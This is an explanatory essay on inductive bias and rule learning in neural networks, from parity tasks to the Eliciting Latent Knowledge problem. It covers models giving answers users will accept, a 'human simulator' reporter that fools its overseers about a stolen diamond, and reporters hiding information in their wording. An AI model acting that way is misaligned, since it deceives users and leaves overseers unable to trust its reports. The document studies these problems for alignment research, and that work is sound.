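# Simple rules that neural networks fail to learn, and what this means for teaching them values

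## What it means for a network to learn a rule

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings, called weights. It turns an input, such as a sentence or a string of digits, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple fixed operation, often replacing negative numbers with zero. A training program finds the weights from examples, without anyone choosing them by hand. What the trained network does with any other input depends on which weights the program found. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn" in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying the internals of networks.

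A network can answer every training example correctly and still compute a different rule from the one its designers intended, one that gives wrong answers on inputs nobody tried. Researchers have studied this largely with small tasks on strings of symbols, because anyone can work out the right answer for every possible input. A similar worry applies to rules such as "be honest", which have no answer key.

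### Networks and training

The standard training method is gradient descent. A program measures how wrong the network's outputs are on a batch of examples. It computes the gradient, which is how much a small change to each weight would raise or lower the error. The program moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this process many times. Any information about the intended rule has to reach the weights through the gradient.

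Two kinds of network come up repeatedly in this research. The first, the recurrent network, reads its input one symbol at a time and keeps a hidden state, a list of numbers that it updates after each symbol. This suits some rules very well. For example, to track whether the number of 1s so far is odd, the network needs only one on-off memory that flips at every 1.

A transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, processes all the symbols in parallel. It converts each symbol into a list of numbers and adds a second list that encodes the symbol's position. In each layer, an operation called attention gives every position a weighted average of information from other positions, with weights that depend on what those positions contain. A small network then transforms the result at each position separately. The number of layers is the same for any input length, so a transformer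 has no loop that it can run once per symbol. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) point out in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* that this makes it awkward, if not impossible, to update a running state symbol by symbol in one pass. A transformer that writes out intermediate steps does have such a loop, since each symbol it writes becomes part of the input for the next pass.

### Six small tasks

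| Task | Rule | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parity | Is the number of ones odd? | 10110 → yes (three ones) |
| Majority | Are more than half of the symbols ones? | 10110 → yes (three of five) |
| First-symbol | What is the first symbol? | 10110 → 1 |
| Indexing | What symbol stands at a given position? | 10110, position 2 → 0 |
| Copying | Repeat the input | 10110 → 10110 |
| Addition | Add two numbers | 386 + 614 → 1000 |

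A person can learn any of these rules in a minute or two, but two of them have a complication that is easy to miss. Copying is easier when all the symbols differ, because the next symbol to write is whatever followed the current one in the input. This method fails on 10110, where a 1 is sometimes followed by a 0 and sometimes by another 1. The complication in addition is carrying. In 386 + 614, the carry runs through every column, so the leading digit of the answer depends on the last digits of the two numbers.

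Current AI can solve some tasks of this kind. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, tested five large language models on a wider set of tasks that includes parity, majority, indexing and binary addition. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, no model solved any of these four at the largest size tested, 128. With reasoning on, GPT-5 solved most of the wider set at that size, but not binary addition. The tasks are useful because they show, under controlled conditions, which rule a network learns from examples alone.

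### Two rules that agree until there are five ones

Suppose the designers want a network to compute parity, and they train it on bit strings of length four or less. An odd number of ones in a string that short can only be one or three, so the rule "there are one or three ones" gives the same answer as "the number of ones is odd" for all 30 such strings. For example, both rules give no for 0110 and yes for 1101.

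At length five the two rules still agree on 31 of the 32 strings. They disagree on 11111, where the right answer is yes because five is odd, but "one or three" gives no. At length ten they disagree on 382 of the 1,024 strings, or 37%. At length twenty they disagree on almost exactly half, so "one or three" is about as accurate as tossing a coin.

Here, parity is the intended rule, the one the designers want the network to learn. "One or three ones" is a proxy rule, which means it matches the intended rule on the training data but not on every input. The training distribution is the kinds of input the network receives in training and how often each occurs. In this case, the inputs are strings of up to four bits. Length generalization means answering correctly on inputs longer than any in training. Zhou and colleagues give the example of training on ten-digit additions and testing on twenty-digit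 ones. A related test, compositional generalization, uses new combinations of familiar parts, such as a blue square after training on red squares and blue circles.

Testing the network on held-back data, the usual safeguard in machine learning, would not catch the proxy here. If engineers hold back six of the 30 strings, a network that computes "one or three" gets all six right. They can distinguish the two rules only by testing inputs from outside the training distribution, and they have to know which inputs to try.

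In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) expect trained networks to often behave like collections of partial programs and rules of thumb. Zhou and colleagues think some loss of accuracy on very long inputs is probably unavoidable, because training is noisy and computers store numbers with limited precision. So a drop in accuracy on longer inputs does not by itself prove that the network has learned a different, well-defined rule.

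### Four reasons a rule may go unlearned

A network can fail to learn a rule because no setting of its weights expresses the rule, because very few settings do, because training gets no signal that moves the weights towards those settings, or because the data also fits other rules.

Researchers call a rule expressible by an architecture if some setting of the weights computes it. *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers* (Zhu and Chiang, 2026) proves that a certain minimal one-layer transformer cannot express parity once the string is long enough. If the small network after its attention step has eight hidden units, the limit is nine bits. The right answer flips each time the count of ones goes up by one, and eight units can produce only a limited number of flips. More data cannot remove this limit, but such a result holds only for the architecture studied. *Overcoming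 a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) presents a two-layer transformer, built by hand, that computes parity at every length, and confirms this on strings of up to 1,000 bits.

Chiang and Cholak trained transformers on parity in the ordinary way, and the networks did not learn it. A rule is learnable if ordinary training finds a working setting of the weights from a feasible amount of data, so parity was expressible but not learnable. One possible cause is that working settings are rare. Zhu and Chiang measure this with exact-solution volume, which is the share of all weight settings within a fixed range that give the right answer on every input of length *n*. This is also the chance that weights drawn at random from that range would solve the task. With the model they chose for each task, the share for first-symbol does not shrink towards zero as strings get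 longer. The share shrinks roughly as 1/(*n* log *n*) for majority and as 1/*n*³ for indexing, so doubling the length cuts the share for indexing to about an eighth.

They then trained these models on strings of up to 51 symbols and tested them at ten times that length. The models reached 100% accuracy on first-symbol, 83% on majority and 60% on indexing, where guessing gives 50%. When they changed how attention uses position, so that the share for indexing shrinks only as 1/*n*, accuracy on indexing rose to 85% with the same training data.

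This is decent evidence that rarity matters, but training does not draw weights at random, and rarity corresponds only loosely to what networks learn. In one variant of Zhu and Chiang's model, solutions to majority become rare much faster, yet the trained networks did slightly better on long strings (88% against 83%). *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) describes an even sharper mismatch. In its setting, a transformer with random weights almost surely fails at first-symbol once the strings are long enough, yet trained transformers reliably learn the task at moderate lengths.

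Even where good settings exist, gradient descent can find them only if the gradient carries information about them. Takhanov (2025), in *The informativeness of the gradient revisited*, explains how to check this by computing the gradient for each rule in a family of possible targets while holding the network's weights fixed. If the gradient barely changes from one target to another, the outcome of training will barely depend on the target, and the network is unlikely to learn it. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017) showed that this happens when the target is a parity over a randomly chosen subset of the bits. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, proved that simple networks similarly fail to learn any one fixed parity over enough bits, even though they can express it.

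Poor accuracy on the training data itself is a sign that a network has learned very little. Altabaa and colleagues trained small transformers on parity with 65,536 examples of eight bits each. There are only 256 different strings of that length, so the examples repeated each one many times. Accuracy on the training data was still only between 50% and 59% across five runs. The networks had learned almost nothing, not even a proxy rule like "one or three".

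The remaining reason, as in the five-ones example, is that several rules fit the data equally well, and nothing in the data favors one over the others. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) documents this in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and genomics. The same training procedure could produce many predictors that did equally well on held-out data but behaved very differently in use.

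When several rules fit the data equally well, the learner's inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some rules over others, determines which one it learns. A common proposal is that networks prefer simple rules, but the meaning of this proposal depends on what counts as simple. Zhou and colleagues conjecture that transformers tend towards the rule with the shortest program in a language whose operations mirror what a transformer can do. Simplicity in this sense (network simplicity, for short) can differ a lot from how briefly a person can state the rule. For example, parity, the rule for whether the number of ones is odd, takes only a short sentence to state but has no short program in that language.

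A strong enough bias can even outweigh data that does tell the rules apart. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues illustrate this with a result about idealized Bayesian learners, which weigh all settings of the weights by how well they fit. After *n* examples, such a learner favours the solution with the smallest value of

*n* × ℓ + λ × log *n*,

where ℓ is the average error per example and λ measures how complex the solution is for that network. Suppose a proxy rule has an error higher by 0.01 and a λ lower by 5. Then the formula favours the proxy until there are a little over 4,000 examples. (These numbers are only an illustration, and the formula is an approximation for large *n*.) The five-ones case could work like this too: adding strings of length five to the training data supplies only one string in 32 that counts against "one or three". Whether gradient descent behaves like the idealized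 learner is a hypothesis, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues present it as one.

The remedy depends on why the network failed to learn the rule. If it cannot fit even its training data, the likely causes are that it cannot express the rule or that the gradient carries no signal. If it fits the training data but fails on longer inputs, rare solutions or ambiguous data are more likely causes. Adding examples on which the intended rule and the proxy differ is a direct test for ambiguity. Changing the architecture is a less clean test for rarity, because it usually changes the inductive bias too. This caveat also applies to Zhu and Chiang's improvement on indexing.

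### Reading a network from the inside

All the tests so far look only at outputs, but researchers can also examine a network's activations, the numbers that pass through its layers while it processes an input. The most common tool is the linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property of the input, such as whether a statement is true, from a weighted sum of the activations. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) explains that the probe is kept simple because a more flexible classifier might score well by constructing complicated boundaries of its own, which would reveal little about how the network lays out the information.

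The usual score for a probe is AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe scores 1, a useless one scores 0.5, and a probe that tends to rank false statements above true ones scores below 0.5. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) report that their probes scored above 0.95 on the kind of material used to fit them. Probes fitted on ordinary true and false statements fell to around 0.55 when a model was telling users what they wanted to hear. One probe, fitted on cases where the user expects falsehoods, scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements.

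A high score shows that the information can be read from the network, but not that the network uses it. Barez and colleagues urge caution in drawing conclusions from the mere presence of the information.

### The same question about honesty

Developers train language models partly on people's judgements of their answers. The intended rule might be "say what you believe", and a possible proxy is "say what people will accept". Both rules produce the same output when the model's belief is correct and the judges can recognize a correct answer. A training set made up of such cases fits both rules, just as the 30 short bit strings fit both "odd" and "one or three". The rules can differ on questions where the judges are mistaken or cannot check the answer, as "odd" and "one or three" do on 11111.

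Ying and colleagues constructed cases of roughly this kind. They asked a model a science or mathematics question, then asked it again with an invented biography in which the user claimed expertise and stated a preferred answer. They collected the cases in which the model dropped its original answer and adopted the user's. These cases show that language models sometimes give an answer the user will accept instead of the one they would otherwise have given. They do not show that the models have learned a general rule of saying what people will accept.

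Theorems about bit strings don't carry over to honesty, so the comparison is only an analogy. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues link simplicity bias to values in general, arguing that it could lead training to replace what people intend with simplistic and dangerous substitutes. For honesty, the questions are whether "say what you believe" and "say what people will accept" agree on all the training data and, if they do, which one a network learns.

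## The case that honesty is a costly rule for a network

There is a serious argument that a network's inductive bias could favour "say what people will accept" over "say what you believe" when both fit the training data:

1. When several rules fit the training data, a network tends to learn the one that is cheapest for it to represent.
2. A rule that people can state briefly may still be expensive for a network. Parity is an example.
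3. To answer honestly, a network has to translate from its own model of the world into human language, and this translation may be complicated.
4. To predict what people would answer, a network needs a model of people. It may already have one, because many other tasks require it.
5. Developers can only label questions that people can answer. On those questions, honest answers and predicted human answers coincide.
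6. So training may produce a network that predicts human answers, even though the developers wanted honest ones.

The point about parity comes from research on small tasks. In 2021, Paul Christiano, a researcher at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, made the points about translation and about reusing a model of people, without relying on parity.

### Honest answers and predicted answers

Christiano considered a simple way to train an honest AI. Developers train a network to do a job, such as trading stocks, and also to answer questions about the world. They use only questions that people can answer reliably, and hope the network will answer harder ones just as truthfully. For example, if it buys shares because it predicts a merger, it should mention the merger when asked.

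Under what Christiano calls the intended policy, the network answers by translating what its own model of the world implies into ordinary language. The alternative is the instrumental policy, predicting what a human would say or, more generally, giving whatever answer scores well in training. The two differ on questions that people can't check. If executives have hidden their merger talks so well that no human analyst would suspect anything, a network following the instrumental policy answers that no merger is coming, while buying shares because its model of the world predicts one.

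Christiano gave two reasons to expect the instrumental policy. First, some of the mistakes people make when they label training data are predictable. If they tend to overlook a chair behind a table, a network that predicts human answers will repeat the error and be marked correct, while an honest answer will be marked wrong. Even a small advantage adds up over a large training set. Second, a network that already predicts human behaviour for its main job can reuse that machinery to answer questions, but it may have to build the translation for honest answers from scratch.

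The worry about mistakes has some experimental support. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) cites two sets of experiments in which optimizing for human feedback taught language models to mislead people. These results aren't evidence about reuse, though, because faulty feedback could have this effect even on a network that could easily learn to be honest.

One response to the problem of reuse is to hide information about people from the network. Christiano examined this idea in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* (2021) but was uncomfortable relying on it, because some information would leak and the method depends on hiding a fixed set of facts from increasingly sophisticated systems. The question-and-answer training may also reveal enough about how people think for the network to work out the rest.

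### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) develops this worry into a thought experiment. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. It operates the machinery in ways too complicated for people to follow, so the owners judge its plans by what a camera will show. One part of the system, the predictor, takes the video so far and a proposed series of actions, and predicts the rest of the video. The system then chooses actions whose predicted video looks good to people.

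But a thief can also produce a video of a safe diamond by putting a picture of the room in front of the camera. To predict this video correctly, the predictor has to take the picture into account, so its internal state contains information about the theft. Christiano and colleagues ask how to train a reporter, an extra part that reads this internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

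The obvious method is to train the reporter on break-ins that people can fully understand. At least two reporters would do perfectly on these. One is the direct translator, which reports what the predictor's own model implies. For example, the predictor might track what occupies each point in space, while people think in categories such as "in the vault" and "in the robber's pack". The direct translator finds the diamond among the points and gives the matching category. The other is the human simulator, which reports what a person would conclude from the actions and the predicted video alone. When a clumsy thief leaves visible traces, both report that the diamond is gone. When the fake picture is perfect, the direct translator still reports that it is gone, but the human simulator reports that it is safe.

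Christiano and colleagues leave open whether training will produce the human simulator. They say it is "not obvious which one gradient descent would find", even if the labels contain no mistakes. They look for the worst case, so they count a training strategy as a failure if they can describe one plausible situation, however unlikely, in which it goes wrong. They also consider it possible that AI systems think mostly in human concepts, which would make translation fairly easy.

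The paper does give an example in which translation needs the longer program. It uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to three simple rules. A predictor tracks every cell, while people see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000 and think in terms of objects that sit still, flicker or move across the grid. The direct translator has to store the exact cell pattern of each kind of object, so its length grows in proportion to the size of the patterns. The human simulator needs only the rules people expect objects to follow, and these grow more slowly. If the objects are large enough, the human simulator can be the shorter program.

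The human simulator in this example contains its own model of people instead of reusing the predictor's. Christiano and colleagues consider this the harder version of the problem, because preventing reuse would not help if building a model of people from scratch still needs fewer resources than the translation.

### Which cost decides the outcome

An example with invented numbers shows what the argument depends on. Suppose it takes 1,000,000 bits to describe the predictor, 50,000 to describe a translator built from scratch, and 2,000 to describe a pointer to an existing model of people ("look up what the person will say"). Describing the honest network then takes 1,050,000 bits in total, and describing the human simulator takes 1,002,000.

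That is a difference of about 5%, but if each extra bit halves the chance that a learner picks a rule, the learner favours the human simulator by a factor of 2 to the power of 48,000. Nobody has shown that gradient descent favours short descriptions that strongly.

The predictor is common to both networks, so only the other costs affect the comparison. The table varies them, again with invented numbers.

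| Assumption | Direct translator | Human simulator | Cheaper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The predictor contains a model of people, and the translator starts from scratch | 50,000 | 2,000 | Simulator |
| The predictor contains a model of people, and the translator can reuse its knowledge of language | 1,500 | 2,000 | Translator |
| The predictor contains no model of people | 50,000 | 80,000 | Translator |
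| The predictor contains no model of people, and its concepts are very unlike human ones | 200,000 | 80,000 | Simulator |

So an easy way to refer to a model of people is not enough to make the network learn the proxy instead of the translation. The crucial assumption is that the translation stays hard to learn even when the network can use everything the predictor already contains.

*Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021), a post that came out of work with Christiano, examines this assumption. A predictor that models people has to contain a lot of information about language, because people use language. The post calls it very plausible that an honest network could reuse enough of this information to cancel the simulator's advantage, but describes two cases where reuse would fail. The predictor might model people as collections of neurons, which would make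 it hard to extract what words mean. Or it might model human reasoning, including its biases, so that a translator copied from it would make the same mistakes people do. The post then assumes the problem is real to study solutions, which is reasonable for that purpose but is not evidence that honesty is costly.

Labelling mistakes can reverse the result even when honesty takes few bits. When the translator takes 1,500 bits, the honest network has a 500-bit advantage over the human simulator. Suppose that each predictable labelling mistake adds 10 bits to the honest network, which has to store an exception, and none to the human simulator. Fifty mistakes then cancel the advantage. If one label in a thousand contains such a mistake, this happens after 50,000 examples.

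Christiano and colleagues think that developers have promising ways to deal with labelling mistakes. Developers could penalize an answer only when a person is confident that another is better, or train a second AI to point out what the person may have missed. They could also look for the few examples that have an unusually large effect on the reporter, and check or discard them. Using less data would help too. If 10,000 examples are enough, an error rate well below one in 10,000 would probably leave no mistakes in the data. Christiano and colleagues concentrate on inductive bias instead, because training could produce the human simulator even with perfect labels.

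### Repairs and their counterexamples

If the training data cannot separate the two reporters, developers could add a penalty that falls more heavily on the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues first considered penalizing complexity, because the human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while the direct translator only has to define each human concept in the predictor's terms. This works if the predictor is small or resembles human thinking, but fails if the predictor is very large and works at a much finer level of detail. To report how many people are in a room, for example, the translator needs fairly simple definitions if the predictor represents solid objects, more complicated ones if it represents molecules, and perhaps even more complicated ones if it represents atoms. The human simulator's complexity stays the same in all three cases. In the table, it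 remains at 80,000 bits while the direct translator's rises from 50,000 to 200,000.

A penalty on computing time looks more promising. The human simulator has to reason from the video to an answer, while the direct translator can look up results the predictor has already computed. But with 10 trillion variables in the predictor, looking things up could take longer than imitating a person's reasoning. Christiano and colleagues were less sure of this counterexample than of their earlier ones. The counterexample works only if the human simulator can answer the training questions quickly, so they left open whether cleverly chosen questions could make honesty the faster strategy.

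They also tried penalizing the reporter for using results from late in the predictor's computation. The direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed that the thief takes the diamond, while the human simulator normally has to wait for the finished video. But a thief might first rig the camera to show a safe diamond, and then steal the diamond only if nobody will notice. Once the camera is rigged, the predictor can compute what people will believe before it can compute whether the theft will happen. A reporter that answers as early as possible would then say that the diamond is safe.

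In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center ran a contest for better ideas and received 197 proposals. *ELK prize results* groups most of them by the counterexamples that defeat them. One group would reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's state. Suppose two situations produce identical videos, but the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. The human simulator gives the same answer in both, while the direct translator gives different answers, so the reward seems to favour honesty. But a human simulator can also get this reward by using the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to choose among the stories that a person would consider possible given the video. Its answers then vary a great deal without being any more truthful.

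Other entrants proposed rewarding only useful variation, such as answers that help a second AI reconstruct the predictor's internal state. A dishonest reporter could still pass information to the second AI through its choice of words or its answers about things no one can check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. Developers can block the simplest codes by restricting the wording and checking the answers for consistency. The Alignment Research Center awarded prizes to these improved versions because it could defeat them only by making an additional pessimistic assumption about how easily a reporter could hide information.

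Another proposal was to train a series of reporters alongside gradually more powerful predictors. Honesty may be the simplest rule for a very simple predictor, and small updates might then be enough to keep the reporter honest. The Alignment Research Center notes that many machine learning researchers are optimistic for a similar reason. Its counterexample is a predictor that acquires a new way of making predictions. To stay honest, the reporter would need a whole new translation, and adding a human simulator for the new part could be simpler. The reporter might then be honest about only some of what the predictor contains.

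Christiano's most ambitious proposal, from 2021, was to offset the information needed to specify the translator by saving information elsewhere in the network. The network gets two outputs, one for honest answers and one for predicted human answers, and its model of people starts out blank. Training then fills in that model, but only with versions that make the two outputs agree on the training questions. Nearly all arbitrary models of people would use words wrongly and fail this test. The requirement to agree therefore supplies information about people that the network would otherwise have to specify separately.

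With the invented numbers from before, specifying the two outputs together takes 52,000 bits. If a random model of people is no more likely to use language correctly than a random translator, the agreement test saves about 50,000 bits. That leaves 2,000, the same number the pointer alone needs. So at best, the two rules need equally many bits under this method. To favour honesty, Christiano added examples where ordinary human answers are wrong and a more careful labelling process gets them right. This helps only if imitating the careful process takes more bits than imitating an ordinary person.

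*Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* identifies serious problems with this calculation. A dishonest network can also shorten its description by using a different test. For instance, it could accept only models of the world that predict one half of each training input from the other half. This might determine most of the model, including its knowledge of language, with a description little longer than the test itself. An honest network could add the same test, but the agreement test would then shorten its description too little to make up for the length of the translator.

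The post also describes a version of the test that checks agreement on all possible questions, so that it no longer depends on the training data. People don't understand every question, so this version requires agreement only where the modelled person does understand. But then a model of a person who understands nothing passes automatically, and the test no longer rules out enough models to offset the translator's complexity. The post calls this problem "rocks for brains" and describes it as basically fatal to this version.

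Christiano and colleagues describe a related repair, which penalizes reporters that work with many different predictors. A direct translator is like a dictionary for one predictor, so describing the translator also gives information about the predictor. A human simulator works with any predictor that produces a video. The counterexample is a human simulator that spot-checks the predictor and gives nonsense answers if the predictor isn't the expected one. This check is easy if the predictor has a short description, as it might if it applied a few physical laws to an enormous number of atoms.

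Most of these counterexamples assume that the human simulator is simpler or faster than the direct translator. They show that the repairs can fail under this assumption, which matters to anyone who wants a guarantee. They provide no evidence about how much complexity or computation honesty requires in real networks.

### From parity to honesty

The results on parity show that a short rule can be hard to learn, so honesty isn't necessarily easy to learn just because "say what you believe" is a short instruction. But many short rules are easy to learn. "Report the first symbol" is about as short as the rule for parity, and Zhu and Chiang's transformers learned it perfectly, so the length of an instruction is weak evidence of how easy or hard it is to learn.

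The failures on parity also differ from the one Christiano describes, in which a network does very well in training because it has learned an easier rule than honesty. Altabaa and colleagues' transformers could not even fit their training data, and developers would notice a question-answerer that did this badly. The proxy "one or three ones" is a better comparison, but it shows only that an easier rule exists, not that a network would prefer it.

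Parity is also unusual in giving no credit for partial progress. On random strings, a network that tracks all the relevant bits except one does no better than chance. Honest reporting is probably not like this. A reporter that translates the predictor's information about diamonds correctly, but not yet its information about cameras, would already get many training questions right. Training could then improve the translation piece by piece. (It could improve a human simulator in the same way, so this doesn't show that honesty would win.)

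Finally, a network that learns parity has to do the whole computation itself, whereas an honest reporter starts from a predictor that has already computed what happened. The reporter only has to read out the answer, which could be very easy or very hard. Christiano and colleagues point out that if a single neuron carries the answer, finding it is relatively straightforward. Reading it out is hard when a familiar human concept corresponds to a very complicated function of the network's internals. Researchers can look for such readouts in existing language models, as a later section describes.

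Training on human text probably makes both honest translation and human simulation easier for a network. It makes the network more likely to use human concepts, which helps with honest translation, and gives it a detailed model of what people say, which helps with human simulation. Experiments on bit strings can't settle which of the two it helps more.

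## The case that networks favour simple rules, human concepts included

Christiano's worry depends on honesty being complicated for a network to represent. The optimistic answer is that networks tend to learn simple rules, and that a network trained on human text already has a simple way to represent honesty. The evidence for the first claim is fairly strong, and it starts from a puzzle about why trained networks work at all.

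A large network can fit almost any set of labels, even random ones. So for a typical training set, a vast number of functions get every training example right and do no better than guessing elsewhere. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* describes an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately produced networks like this by rewarding them for doing badly on a separate set of examples. The resulting networks were nearly perfect on the training data and no better than chance on held-out data, though their weights were usually close to those of networks that generalize well. Ordinary training doesn't end up at such solutions, so the fact that unintended rules outnumber the intended one isn't enough to conclude that a network will probably learn an unintended rule.

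### Random networks often compute simple functions

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), Mingard, Rees and colleagues looked for the source of this good behaviour in untrained networks. They gave a network random weights, recorded which function it computed, and repeated this 100 million times.

The functions took seven bits as input and gave a yes or no answer. There are 128 strings of seven bits, so each function can be written as a list of 128 answers, and there are about 3 × 10³⁸ such lists. Almost all of them have no pattern, so if every list were equally likely, a patterned one would almost never turn up. But the random networks produced lists with short descriptions, such as the same answer every time, far more often than lists with long ones.

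Nobody can compute the length of the shortest possible description in general, so Mingard and colleagues estimated it with a compression method that looks for repeated patterns. The probability that a random network computes a function *f* then roughly obeys a bound:

P(*f*) ≤ 2^(−*a* × *K*(*f*) + *b*)

*K*(*f*) is the description length in bits, and *a* and *b* are constants that do not depend on *f*. If *a* is 1, each extra bit halves the function's maximum probability, so 20 extra bits reduce it by a factor of about a million. The formula gives only an upper limit, so a function with a short description may still be rare.

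Complex functions outnumber simple ones, since the number of functions with description length *K* grows roughly as 2^*K*. When *a* is 1, each extra bit doubles the number of functions and halves the probability of each, so all levels of complexity get about the same total probability. If *a* is even slightly lower, the total is larger for complex functions. With *a* at 0.8, for example, functions of length 100 would together be about 65,000 times as likely as functions of length 20.

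Mingard and colleagues tested whether this preference matters for learning by weakening it. In networks that use tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, larger initial weights make simple functions less dominant. The researchers trained networks with small and with large initial weights on 64 of the 128 strings until the networks made no mistakes, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit such a training set, and a learner that picks one of them at random does no better than guessing. The networks with small initial weights made significantly fewer errors than those with large ones when the target was simple, but both did poorly when it was very complex.

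The networks with large initial weights were still strongly biased towards simplicity. Mingard and colleagues estimate that these networks were about 10²⁵ times as likely to compute one of the simplest functions as an average one. But there are so many more complex functions than simple ones that the networks were still more likely to compute a complex one.

They also predicted the outcome of training without training any networks. For each level of complexity, they multiplied the share of random networks at that level by the chance that the best functions there would fit the training examples. The result matched the main pattern in the trained networks, which suggests that gradient descent largely preserves a preference that exists before training. Networks trained to recognize handwritten digits and small photographs also did worse with larger initial weights, though they were too big for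 the full calculation.

Mingard and colleagues ran the training 1,000 times for each of three targets, and the networks with a stronger preference for simplicity typically learned a function *simpler* than the target. So a preference for simplicity protects against needlessly complicated rules, but not against a proxy rule that is simpler than the intended one.

These were small networks without attention. In his Oxford doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, Mingard (2025) cites a related finding by Goldblum and colleagues that even language models with random weights tend to produce sequences that compress well. But Mingard and colleagues think much of the recent progress in models like GPT-4 probably comes from biases that training adds, which their method does not measure.

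### Deep learning as a search for short programs

Some researchers, including many at the leading AI companies, suspect that deep learning is a practical form of program synthesis, meaning that it searches for short programs that explain the data. A program here is a computation built from simple, reusable steps, each of which uses only a few inputs.

The theoretical model for this idea is an ideal learner that Ray Solomonoff described in the 1960s. It considers every possible program, gives more weight to shorter ones and discards those that contradict the data. It would eventually learn any pattern that a computer can generate, but no computer can run it, and even approximations take exponential time. According to the hypothesis, gradient descent gets similar results by a completely different method.

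Part of the evidence comes from looking inside networks. As Mingard's thesis describes, Olah and colleagues traced how an image-recognition network detects round objects. The network divides up the problem as a programmer might. Some units respond to short curves, later ones combine these into longer curves, and still later ones combine those into wheels or pupils.

The hypothesis would also explain why the same network generalizes from real labels but only memorizes random ones. A short program can often produce real data, but not random labels. And it would explain why networks with different architectures often develop similar internal representations. If only a few efficient programs can do a job, separate searches should find similar ones.

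### How a network learned to add on a clock

The best-understood example is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, 100 + 20 gives 7, because 120 is one full turn plus 7. Researchers train a small transformer on, say, 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and hold back the rest.

The network soon gets every training pair right but does no better than chance on the held-back pairs, so it has in effect stored a table of answers. If training continues long after this point, accuracy on the held-back pairs jumps to nearly perfect within a few thousand steps. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

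Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights what such a network had learned. To add *a* and *b*, it does the following:

1. It places each number on a circle. The number *a* gets the angle 2π*ka*/113, where *k* is a whole number called the frequency, and the network stores the sine and cosine of this angle. It does this for a handful of frequencies.
2. It combines the two numbers with identities from school trigonometry, such as cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*. This gives the sine and cosine of the summed angle. Full turns drop out automatically, just as they do on a clock.
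3. It scores each possible answer *c* by cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113), added up over the frequencies. For the right answer, every one of these cosines is 1.

The network needs several frequencies because a single frequency hardly separates neighbouring answers. At frequency 1, an answer that is off by one scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. At frequency 40, the same wrong answer scores −0.61. Adding the scores from both frequencies gives 2 for the right answer and about 0.39 for its neighbour.

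Accuracy on new pairs jumps suddenly, but the trigonometric method behind it forms gradually. Mingard's thesis recounts Nanda and colleagues' finding that the method develops while the network still relies on memorized answers. The jump comes when the method becomes more important than the memorized answers, which the network then prunes.

Weight decay, a penalty on large weights that applies throughout training, probably causes this switch. The table and the trigonometric method both fit the training data, but the trigonometric method does so with smaller weights.

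In this case the network learned the intended rule, which was more compact than the alternative. Christiano feared the opposite for honesty. But the alternative here was a table of thousands of separate answers, and a human simulator that reuses an existing model of people would be much more compact than that.

Supporters of the program-synthesis hypothesis concede that such clean results are rare. In real language models, the same methods explain only a small part of the network. The known cases show that networks *can* learn programs built from parts, but they don't show that networks always do so or consistently prefer short programs. Supporters point out that someone who studied a game console's chip one transistor at a time would not find the game's program, although it is there. This is a good reason not to count the apparent mess against the hypothesis, but it doesn't make the mess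 supporting evidence.

Supporters also acknowledge two theoretical gaps. Nobody has a precise definition of the program that a network has learned. Weights can change smoothly from implementing one program to implementing another, with no obvious point at which the program switches. It is also unclear how gradient descent, which uses only the slope at its current position, could find short programs when known methods of searching for them take exponential time.

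### Pointing to a concept the network already has

None of these experiments involves values, so the argument about honesty needs a further step. Human text is full of people who lie, confess, keep promises and catch each other out, and a network predicts it better if it can represent the difference between an honest speaker and a dishonest one. By the time developers train the network to be honest, it may already have the concept, in which case training only has to pick out that concept rather than teach it from scratch.

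*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives a recent version of this idea. It proposes that language models learn to simulate many characters during pre-training, when they first learn to predict text, and that later training elicits and refines one of them, the Assistant. Anthropic's shorter presentation of the theory, *persona selection model*, describes human-like behaviour as the default and adds that the company would not know how to train an assistant that was not human-like. Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* applies the idea to values, arguing that later training works because it selects among norms the model has already learned from text.

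If this is right, honesty is more like the 1,500-bit translator in the earlier invented example than the 50,000-bit one. People who disagree about the small-task experiments could still agree on this, because the argument is about pre-training on text, which the small networks didn't have.

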